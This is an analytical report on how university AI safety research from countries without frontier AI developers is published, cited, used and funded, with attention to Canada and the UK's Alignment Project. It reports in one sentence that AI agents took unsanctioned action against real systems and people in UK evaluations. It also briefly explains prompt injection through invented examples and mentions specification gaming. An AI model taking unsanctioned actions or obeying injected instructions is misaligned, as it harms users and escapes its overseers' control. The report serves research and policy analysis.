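# What university labs in countries without frontier AI companies contribute to AI safety research

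## Which countries and which research are meant

AI safety research is research on preventing harm from AI systems. Researchers do it at the companies that build the systems and in government institutes, non-profit organisations and universities. Much of the university work comes from cities such as Zurich, Montreal, Toronto, Tübingen and Singapore, in countries where nobody builds the strongest models. Researchers there mostly study systems that others built, usually in the United States or China.

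There is no agreed definition of AI safety research. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that grew out of a 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park in England, covers only risks that arise among the most capable systems. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. The same papers would therefore produce a higher count of safety research under the 2025 scope than under the 2026 one, so a count means little unless its definition is given.

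### Frontier models and who builds them

Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, such as drafting text, writing code and making images. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable in existence at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The bar for a frontier model rises as models improve. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of March 2023, scores about 126 on a capability scale that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many test results. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of the model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scores about 140 but is not considered a frontier model.

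Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, published a new version of its own index on 27 October 2026. These were the best scores it gave for six of the main developers:

| Developer | Home country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
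| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 |

Any longer list should include Meta and xAI in the United States and Alibaba in China. The order changes fast. Souissi (2026) reported in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* that within two weeks Google had moved to the top with another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60 points to Claude's 59.

This report counts China as a country with frontier AI companies because several Chinese companies are only a few months behind the American leaders, which sets China apart from the remaining countries. By Epoch AI's measure, American companies built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in one set of coding tests and "all but erased" the American lead, in the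 words of Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Judging by the October scores above, that description seems too strong.

### Countries without a frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places frontier development in only two jurisdictions, the United States and China. It compares AI rules in twenty others, which it calls "middle-powers": the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Switzerland and, counted separately, the European Union; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria in Africa; and Canada, Brazil, Peru and Chile in the Americas.

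Their test has two parts. No developer with headquarters in the jurisdiction may have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and 10²⁶ is the threshold in Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The jurisdiction must also have some influence, whether through its market, its standing in the region or its rule-making. The second requirement suits a study of regulation, but this report drops it because a good university laboratory can be in a country with no regulatory influence. Here, a country without a frontier developer means any country except the United States and China, whether or not it is among the twenty.

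The compute threshold is a crude test of which countries have frontier AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, well above the threshold. Its estimate for OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5, is below the threshold at 6.6 × 10²⁵, and its estimates for the leading Chinese models of 2025 are lower still, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Some of these figures are openly speculative, but applying the threshold strictly to the models of 2025 would have excluded both China and GPT-5. China is included because of how its models perform, and it seems fair to judge the doubtful countries by the same standard.

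The United Kingdom is the hardest country to classify, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Schwab and colleagues count Britain as a middle power and discuss only France and Canada as boundary cases, although their headquarters test, read literally, could put Britain on the other side. Epoch AI lists the Gemini models under both the United Kingdom and the United States, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compendium of AI statistics, files DeepMind's research under Google when it counts by organisation. Either classification of Britain is defensible, but the choice determines which side of the comparison every Oxford and Cambridge paper falls on, so it is sensible to give Britain's figures separately every time.

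France has Mistral, which released Large 4 in October. Mistral says the model has one trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), of which 49 billion are active at once. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents: 41% for Large 4, level with China's GLM-5.3, and 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On this test, Mistral has caught up with some of the Chinese companies but not with Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% when Artificial Analysis ran the same benchmark.

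A rough calculation also puts Large 4 well below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). With 49 billion active parameters, that is about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so Large 4 would need some 340 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Leading models train on tens of trillions, according to Stanford HAI. Later rounds of training add operations, but probably not enough to close the gap. France stays in the group, but by a smaller margin than a year ago.

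Canada is easier to classify as a country without a frontier AI company. Cohere, in Toronto, competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers, and Axios describes its Command A+ models as systems that a company can run privately to keep its data in-house. Serving those customers is a different business from building the most capable model in the world. Schwab and colleagues put Cohere below the compute line, along with Mistral.

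Stanford HAI credits South Korea with five notable models in 2025, behind only the United States with 50 and China with 30. Canada, France and the United Kingdom had one each. But a notable model need not be a frontier model. Epoch AI, which compiles the underlying list, includes models for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for being highly cited. Naver, one of the main Korean developers, tunes its HyperCLOVA X for the Korean market. The United Arab Emirates' Falcon models are aimed at Arabic, regional uses and smaller devices, according to Axios. Both countries can train large models, but so can many others. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts systems trained with at least 10²³ operations, which is a thousandth of California's threshold. Training runs at that scale cost hundreds of thousands of dollars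 or more.

A paper usually counts toward the country of its authors' institution, whatever their nationality. A paper by a Canadian at Stanford, for example, counts as American. Bengio and colleagues also identify their contributors by institution. They list Maksym Andriushchenko under the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and David Duvenaud under the University of Toronto, and give no nationality for either.

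Sources give different country totals partly because they count joint work differently. Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so a model by a Toronto and a Stanford researcher counts once for Canada and once for the United States. Our World in Data goes by the authors' primary organisation. People who count papers face the same choice, and Stanford HAI's rule inflates the totals of small countries whose researchers often collaborate abroad.

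### Six terms

Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when its inputs are unusual or chosen to make it fail. University researchers can often study this from outside, by giving the system such inputs and observing how it responds.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Schwab and colleagues distinguish it from verification, which checks whether a claim about a model is true. Evaluations can turn up unwanted behaviour. The same study cites the UK AI Security Institute, which across ten evaluation runs recorded nineteen events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

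A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models much as a school exam compares pupils. For instance, HLE-Diamond has 1,000 expert-level questions, and Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it and GPT-6 Astra at 64%. Like exam papers, benchmarks leak, and a model trained on the questions may do well without being any more capable. Partly for this reason, 60% of Artificial Analysis's index now rests on tests with private questions or answers. An academic group that publishes its whole test set helps other researchers but also shortens the test's useful life.

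A system card is the document in which a developer reports the tests it ran on a model before release. It is unusually valuable for tracing influence because it is one of the few places where a company may state whose tests it used.

Compute is the processing power used to train, run or study AI models, usually measured in graphics processors (GPUs) or GPU-hours. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) calls it "a critical ingredient" of AI development. Epoch AI also explains that lawmakers have begun to use the amount of training compute as a threshold because it tracks a model's test results fairly well.

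A national AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models or funds and coordinates safety research, whatever its official name. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have such an institute or an equivalent, and of these only the European Union's AI Office can act on what an evaluation finds. If a university's work reaches one of the others, someone else has to decide whether to act on it.

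### Published, used, decisive

Publishing research, having it used and changing a decision with it are separate achievements that need different evidence. The paper itself is enough to show publication. Evidence of use is a document showing that a developer or government used the research, such as a system card that reports results on a university's benchmark or an institute's account of running a university's test. Evidence of a changed decision is a document showing that a developer or government acted differently because of the research, for instance by delaying a release, rebuilding a safeguard or redrafting a rule.

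It is hard to show that a company fixed a flaw because of a paper. A company that fixes a flaw a week after a paper describes it may have found the flaw on its own a month earlier. The company's statement that the paper prompted the fix is fairly conclusive, but close timing alone is not.

In an invented example, a laboratory in Zurich publishes a paper on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task. The researchers try 300 attacks on a dozen downloadable models, and every model fails badly. Over the next two years 1,400 other papers cite the paper, which makes it a great success by academic standards. Most cite it in their opening paragraph as proof that the problem exists, and others compare new attacks with the ones it tested.

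The developers' system cards report prompt-injection tests that their own staff wrote and do not mention the Zurich attacks. No safety institute ran those attacks, no company held back a product because of them, and no government changed its guidance. The paper meets the criterion of publication but not those of recorded use or a changed decision, because its citations show only how often other researchers mentioned it.

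Suppose a second paper, from Singapore, has 40 citations. One developer runs the paper's attacks on its agent before a release and prints the failure rate in the system card, which is recorded use. If the developer also writes that this failure rate led it to keep the agent from accessing users' email for another month, that is a changed decision. A ranking by citations would put the Singapore paper far below the Zurich one.

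The test is strict and will miss some research that companies used. Companies have grown more secretive. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about some of their largest systems. An engineer could also read the Zurich paper and fix the company's agent without leaving any record. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that nobody used the work, and weakest where a company publishes least. Recorded use can also overstate a paper's influence, since a developer may report a famous benchmark simply because its rivals do, and then ignore the score.

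## What publication counts show

Publication is the easiest of the three achievements to measure. The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data group at Georgetown University. Its Research Almanac is a public dashboard of English-language papers on AI and other new technologies, and the current release covers 2019 to 2024. Researchers at American institutions wrote or co-wrote 11,829 of the AI safety papers, or 21%, which implies a total of about 56,000.

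### How ETO picks out safety papers

AI safety has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main research archives, so ETO had to write its own definition, which it describes as "broad by design". It counts research that aims to make AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This covers robustness, explainability (finding out why a system gave a particular answer), alignment with human values, unwanted bias, monitoring and control, and testing systems where people use them. The definition excludes research agendas, studies of the field itself, philosophical arguments about what fairness is, and most work on privacy.

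Staff then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each one as safety research or not. Other researchers independently reviewed 256 of them and reached the same verdict 75% of the time. That is rather low for analysts using the same written definition, and it suggests that the boundary of the field is unclear even to professional analysts.

ETO used these papers and another 15,000 unlabelled ones to build a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. ETO first wrote 83 rough rules, most of them keyword searches, to give each paper a provisional label, then trained the classifier on those labels. It ran the classifier over the AI papers in its Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of more than 280 million scholarly records, but only those with an English title or abstract. This requirement excludes much Chinese-language work.

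According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO) *Documentation* for the corpus, about 73% of the papers the classifier picked from a staff-labelled set were safety papers, and it found about 80% of the safety papers in that set. The two errors partly cancel. If the classifier picks 1,000 papers, about 730 are safety papers, which is 80% of a true total of about 915, so the count is about 9% too high. The real excess is probably larger, because ETO took some of the labelled papers from safety-related conferences and workshops, where safety papers are common. ETO earlier estimated that safety papers make up about 2% of AI research as a whole, and when they are that rare, even a low rate of false positives adds many wrong papers to the count.

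### Papers by country

These are the ten countries with the most safety papers in 2019–2024:

| Country | Articles | Global share | Citations per article | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 48.1 | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 35.5 | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 32.3 | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 37.8 | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 13.0 | 1,481% |
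| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 39.8 | 137% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 50.9 | 177% |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 32.0 | 109% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 25.5 | 176% |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 26.9 | 130% |

Eight of the ten countries on the list have no frontier developer, if Britain is counted among them, and publication counts grew faster in all eight than in the United States. Switzerland and Singapore are too small to make the list, regardless of how good their laboratories are.

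The totals include papers by company and government researchers as well as university researchers. Germany's total includes papers from the engineering company Robert Bosch, which contributed to 93 worldwide. Britain's presumably includes papers by Google DeepMind's staff in London, which is another reason to keep the British figures separate.

Comparing one release of the Almanac with the next is not a reliable way to find a trend. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, attributed 30% of about 45,000 papers, or roughly 13,500, to American authors. The current release has fewer American papers for a later period, although American output was growing. The drop is probably due to data changes that the group described in *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. The group corrected millions of author affiliations, which lowered some publication counts,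 and dropped a commercial database that had supplied roughly 7% of the corpus.

### Which countries' papers get cited

Citations per article is a poor way to compare countries, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. India's and China's output grew fastest, so their papers tend to be newer and their citation averages look worse than they should.

The Almanac offers a fairer measure in some sections, where a switch restricts the figures to top-cited articles. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the dashboard defines these as the 10% with the most citations in each publication year. The second of the Almanac's two country tables fits that definition. It lists 1,643 papers for the United States, or 30% of the set, so the whole set has about 5,500, close to a tenth of 56,000.

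If a paper's country made no difference to its citations, about 10% of each country's papers would be top-cited. Australia has 1,186 safety papers and 230 of them are top-cited. Dividing 230 by 1,186 gives 19%, nearly twice the expected rate. The same division works for every country that appears in both tables:

| Country | All articles | Top-cited articles | Top-cited rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1,186 | 230 | 19% |
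| Canada | 1,486 | 209 | 14% |
| United States | 11,829 | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 14% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 313 | 13% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 264 | 10% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 100 | 10% |
| India | 2,327 | 100 | 4% |

China's rate is almost the same as America's, although its papers average fewer citations. India's rate stays low even after correcting for the age of papers, so the newness of Indian papers does not explain their few citations.

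Singapore has 165 top-cited articles, the seventh most in the world. Its full article count is too small for the first table, so it is no higher than Japan's 931, and at least about 18% of Singapore's articles must be top-cited. France has enough articles for the first table, but at most 99 of them are top-cited, which is less than 9%.

The 10% benchmark is slightly too low. The eight countries in the table have a combined rate of 12.7%, which cannot all be due to talent. Some papers in the collection have no recorded country and seem to attract fewer citations, which raises the rate for the rest above 10%. Successful joint papers also count for several countries. Against a benchmark of 13%, Germany and Italy are somewhat below average, Britain is average, and Canada is level with the United States and China. Australia and Singapore still stand out. Australia's rate is six percentage points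 above the benchmark, and with 1,186 papers, chance alone would typically move it by about one point.

Small countries do worse in the list of organisations. The Technical University of Munich, with 340 papers, is the only organisation outside the United States and China in the top ten for all safety papers. When only top-cited papers are counted, Munich drops out of the top ten and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore enters at ninth, with 75. Nanyang contributed to 45% of Singapore's top-cited safety papers, so the departure of a few professors could noticeably change the national figure.

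### Joint papers

ETO gives every country on a paper full credit, as Stanford HAI does with AI models. The alternative is fractional counting, which divides one unit of credit among the countries. In *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, Hung (2025) gives the example of a paper with four American authors, one Chinese author and one French author. Under fractional counting, the United States gets four-sixths of a paper, and China and France get one-sixth each. Under ETO's rule, each country would get credit for a whole paper.

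When each country represented on a paper gets full credit for it, country totals overlap, so adding them counts some papers more than once. In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and found 608 documents on AI safety. They added the American, British and German shares and concluded that the three countries account for over 65% of the output. But the totals for their top twenty countries come to 716 documents, 108 more than they found. The three countries' combined share could therefore be well under 65%.

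Each country also gets full credit for a paper's citations, so a highly cited paper by nine authors in Beijing and one in Sydney counts as a whole top-cited paper for Australia. According to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which used Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) data on all AI research, Britain and Australia are China's most frequent research partners after the United States. ETO's *Singapore's no exception* describes a rapid rise in joint AI papers by Singaporean and Chinese authors. The two countries with the highest citation rates therefore both have strong research ties to China, and their partners' work may explain some of their success.

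The Emerging Technology Observatory publishes data that would allow a partial check. According to its *Documentation*, the cross-border dataset counts joint safety papers for each pair of countries, so a paper from New York, Oxford and Peking universities counts for three pairs. However, the dataset has no citation figures, and it leaves out any year in which a pair produced fewer than 25 joint papers, which probably excludes most links between two small countries.

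American safety researchers depend less on foreign partners. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, found that a large majority of papers by American safety researchers have no foreign co-author. Among those that do, China has been the most common partner since 2017, when it overtook Britain.

Raw counts of joint papers partly reflect size, since two countries with many researchers will write many papers together even without especially close ties. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) corrects for this by comparing real collaboration and citation links with randomly drawn ones. By this measure, the United States and China have long been growing more separate, although they wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, the most of any pair of countries,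 according to The National.

### Narrower counts

The Scopus study is useful despite problems with its arithmetic, because it defines the field very differently from ETO. Azmi and colleagues searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI", from 1995 to June 2025. Their search finds only work that uses one of these phrases, and it returned about one document for every ninety in ETO's collection.

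China has almost three times as many papers as Britain in ETO's data, but in Scopus Britain has 115 and China has 49. The United States still leads in Scopus, with 227. Germany has 55, Australia 30, Canada 28, Singapore 17 and Switzerland 15.

Totals this small can depend on a single author. The University of Louisville in Kentucky ties with Oxford for first place among institutions, at 25 documents each. That seems to be due to Louisville's Roman Yampolskiy, the most prolific author in the study, who also has 25. Even a narrow search can return irrelevant documents, and a review of battery management for aircraft is among the twenty most cited.

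The United States and China together account for at most 276 of the 608 documents, and fewer if some documents count toward both. Another 17 list no author. The remaining documents, at least 315 or just over half, have authors with no recorded institution in either country. Excluding all British documents as well leaves at least 200, about a third of the total. In ETO's broader collection, at least two-thirds of papers have no recorded American or Chinese author, but that figure is less useful because an unknown number of those papers have no recorded country.

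Countries without a frontier developer therefore publish a large part of the research labeled AI safety. But the phrase search probably doesn't find the work that matters most. The documents it finds average 6.5 citations each, far below any country's average in ETO's table, even allowing for differences between the databases. Much of the influential work evidently uses other terms.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compare six universities with five companies in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

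The universities published more safety papers than the companies, but the companies' work was cited more. Before any adjustment for shared authorship, the universities had 795 safety papers and the companies 383. When credit for shared papers is divided, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, the average company paper had 78 citations and the average university paper 22. After allowing for topic, a company paper had about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for a university paper.

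A single missing paper can badly distort citation totals. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research, which was 17,709, by nearly three-quarters.

Universities seem to cover subjects that companies neglect. Overall, they wrote a little over two generative AI papers for every company paper, but the ratio was 53 to 8 on misinformation and 53 to 9 on medical uses. Ethics and bias were also far more prominent in the universities' work than in the companies'.

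All six universities are American, though, so the comparison leaves out Toronto, Montreal, Zurich, Tübingen and Singapore, as well as Oxford and Tsinghua. It supports the claim that leading companies are cited more than leading American universities, and a reasonable guess is that they are cited more than most foreign ones too. It doesn't show whether a university in a country without a frontier developer does better or worse than an American one. ETO's national rates, though rough, are better evidence on that point, and they show no general disadvantage. Canada's rate matches that of the United States, and Australia's is higher.

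### Does the broad definition inflate the figures?

Most of the 56,000 papers in the Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO) count probably have little to do with the models that worry governments. The Almanac's list of the ten companies with the most safety papers includes Bosch, a car parts supplier, with 93 papers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, even though the tenth company has only 76. The list therefore measures something other than work on frontier models. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* describes notable clusters of work from 2017–2022, most of it done before ChatGPT, including algorithmic fairness, gender bias, data poisoning (corrupting the examples a system learns from) and out-of-distribution detection (noticing when an input is unlike anything in training).

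ETO's broad definition also counts much of both AI safety and AI ethics research as safety, though researchers in the two fields mostly ignore each other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assembled 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,775 on AI ethics, and used a language model to score how far each paper dealt with the other field. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Their safety collection is narrower than ETO's. It includes preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and new results often appear as preprints or blog posts.

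The usual reply is that work on older systems, especially on robustness, carries over to newer ones. An image classifier that misreads a doctored road sign and an AI agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page are both vulnerable because an attacker controls part of their input. Researchers also use some of the same methods on both, such as searching automatically for inputs that cause a failure and testing each defence against an attacker who knows how it works. A laboratory that had spent years on image classifiers had a head start when language models arrived.

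*Unintentional AI safety research* extends the reply, arguing that research with no safety purpose can hold safety lessons. Its example is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that won the American championship of a role-playing game in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting a loophole in the rules. Researchers now call this specification gaming, meaning that a system meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the goal's purpose. Almost any AI paper might count as safety research by this standard, which is a reason not to use it for counting publications.

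The reply is convincing for robustness but much weaker for the rest. A method for removing bias from a credit-scoring formula with a dozen variables probably does little for a large language model. Even for robustness, the argument shows only that older work could help, not which papers did.

A broad definition of AI safety skews comparisons between countries because their mixes of topics differ. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, found 389 papers with American authors and 79 with British ones, and Britain was ahead of China. On the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) page for *adversarial machine learning*, a field closely related to robustness, China leads with 8,984 articles to America's 6,064. China's count there is higher than its entire safety count, so ETO does not treat the whole field as safety. A definition of safety will therefore favour Britain if it gives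 more weight to bias, and China if it gives more weight to adversarial work.

The sceptic is therefore right about the middle of the ranking, where a different definition could easily reorder Germany, Britain, Canada and Australia. The broader result is more reliable, because at least half the literature in the narrow phrase search also came from outside the United States and China. The high citation rates of Australia and Singapore are too large to be noise, but they may come from popular topics with no bearing on frontier models.

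### Citations and use

None of these counts shows that a company or government used the research. The most-cited document in the Scopus study, with 104 citations, proposes independent audits as a way to govern AI safety, but the citations don't show that it led anyone to carry one out. ETO also tracks citations in patents, which come closer to measuring commercial use, but a company that uses a university's test to check a model before release has no reason to file a patent.

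Citation counts may be least complete for researchers at frontier AI companies, the readers whose use of the work matters most. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex, a widely used open index and one of the sources for ETO's corpus, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they had to collect them from the company's website. If an Anthropic researcher uses an attack developed in Zurich and credits it in a report on that website, the Zurich paper may gain no citation. ETO's other sources, which include preprint servers, would cover some of these reports but probably not system cards, which companies publish as product documents rather than research papers.

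## What funding records show

Funding records show which questions funders were willing to pay universities to study, and how much. They can't show that a company or government acted on the findings, because a grant usually comes years before anyone uses the research. Readers can also easily mistake a five-year total for a one-year sum, a promise for a payment, or an AI budget for a safety budget. Canada is a good place to tell these apart, because its government publishes its grant agreements and the organisation that distributes the money describes the projects it picks.

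### Canada's grants to universities

Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million, according to *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025). The institute has two research streams, which the Government of Canada (2025) described when it joined a British-led research fund. In one stream, the National Research Council leads projects that the government directs. In the other, CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research in Toronto, funds projects that researchers propose, and this is the stream that visibly reaches universities.

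The Government of Canada has published its agreement with CIFAR, which is worth C$27 million and runs from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029, an average of about C$6.1 million a year. The figure is the value of the agreement, not a record of payments. The expected results include supplying policy makers with "AI Safety knowledge resources" and training researchers. CIFAR could achieve both without anyone acting on the findings.

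*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. That is about 39% of the average annual amount. Ten projects got C$100,000 each for one year. The other two, called Solution Networks, got C$700,000 each over two years, so the 2025 awards pay for only about C$1.7 million of research in their first year.

CIFAR added four projects in February 2026 and eight in March. This is how the Canadian money looks by stage:

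| Canadian federal money | Amount | Period | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with CIFAR | C$27 million | Nov 2024 – Mar 2029 | Signed |
| 12 CIFAR projects, 2025 | C$2.4 million | One or two years | Awarded from CIFAR's programme |
| 4 CIFAR projects, February 2026 | C$660,000 | One year, perhaps two | Awarded from CIFAR's programme |
| 8 CIFAR projects, March 2026 | Over C$1 million | Not stated | Awarded from CIFAR's programme |
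| Canadian AI Safety Institute, June 2026 | C$50 million | Not stated | Promised |
| LawZero, September 2026 | C$150 million | Not stated | Committed |

The 24 projects add up to a little over C$4 million in just under 17 months. At an even pace, CIFAR would have awarded about C$8.5 million of the C$27 million by then. The gap isn't alarming in itself, because new programmes start slowly and CIFAR made its first awards only in June 2025. But awarding the rest by March 2029 would take about C$7.6 million a year, roughly three times the 2025 total.

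CIFAR may be spending more than these awards total, since it presumably also pays for staff and events. Davidson also credits the programme with a study at Toronto's Vector Institute of 11 leading AI models and an "AI Safety Studio" at Mila, the Montreal AI institute. Neither is among the 12 projects CIFAR announced in 2025.

### What a small grant pays for

A C$100,000 grant supports up to two postdoctoral researchers for a year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Two researchers at C$50,000 each would use the whole grant, so a professor who hires two must already have a laboratory and probably other money.

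Gauthier Gidel of the Université de Montréal, for example, is using one of these grants to automate the search for inputs that make a language model misbehave. He is borrowing methods from older robustness work on attacks against image classifiers. Sheila McIlraith at the University of Toronto is working on ways to extract formal rules from documents such as training manuals, so that people can check an AI agent's behaviour against them.

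The four grants of February 2026 are larger, at C$165,000 for one year with a possible second. They also include computing resources and expert support (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta won one of them to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary testing to detect. If a model does something dangerous once in ten million requests, a tester who tries a million requests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a company serving a billion requests a day would have about a hundred failures daily. Statisticians have tools for estimating how often such rare events occur, and Jiang plans to apply them to language models.

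Most of the 2025 money, C$1.4 million of C$2.4 million, went to the two Solution Networks. One is building a free tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence. The other studies how language models treat Nigerian Pidgin English, which over 140 million people speak and which models often wrongly flag as toxic. Both projects are useful, but much of the Pidgin project would not count as safety research under the narrower scope of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

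*CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes the eight projects of March 2026, which approach safety through the social sciences and humanities. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, for instance, are designing a way to certify AI systems for particular professional roles, and a Toronto psychologist is testing whether a chatbot's displays of empathy lead people to trust bad medical advice. Counting the full C$27 million for AI safety as money for controlling frontier models would greatly overestimate Canada's spending on that problem.

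### Safety money and AI money

In June 2026 Canada's federal government published a new AI strategy with C$2.3 billion in spending, including C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Swensrude, 2026, *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*). The institute's share is about 2%. The strategy also has C$130 million for commercialising AI research. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) describes this as partly support for founders who build startups on research ideas.

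The C$50 million is a pledge, and it is unclear how much of it universities will receive. The law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Canada federal government releases refreshed national AI strategy*, says the money is for transparent evaluations of AI models, which the institute could run with its own staff. FIPA's *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* mentions monitoring emerging risks and advancing research, and calls the strategy "light on timelines and details". The amount is the same as the C$50 million of 2024, so adding the two to get C$100 million for safety could count the same money twice.

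The Canadian government has committed far more money to a single AI company than to its university safety programme. In March 2025 it finalised up to C$240 million for Cohere's C$725 million computing project (Government of Canada, 2025), almost nine times the value of the whole CIFAR agreement. A country can therefore spend heavily on AI and say a lot about safety while giving little of the money to safety researchers.

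### The Alignment Project

The four C$165,000 grants are part of the Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. Alignment research is the study of how to build AI that does what people intend and stays under human control.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund began with over £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, or about 21% of the total. The other company backers are Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Public partners include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, CIFAR and two British research agencies. Philanthropic partners include Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

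More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff at the UK institute assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. They helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. Sixty proposals won funding, which is about one in thirteen of all applications and well over half of the shortlist.

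Official accounts differ on whether the £27 million has been awarded. The UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes the money as available and announces a second round for that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's website for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, reports that the first round awarded over £27 million and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the website is right, the average was about £450,000, though some of that may be computing credits.

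The winners come from only eight countries. American universities did well in this British-led fund, and Stanford alone has at least three projects. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* lists two of them. The third, on making the training of AI models more predictable, is one of the examples the UK institute highlights.

At least six projects are outside Britain and the United States: four in Toronto and Edmonton, one at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, and one at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen. If Britain and the United States are two of the eight countries, then four countries besides Canada and Germany have at least one winner each. That would bring the minimum to ten of the sixty projects, at most nine of which are known or likely to be in universities and similar research institutes. The true number could be much higher.

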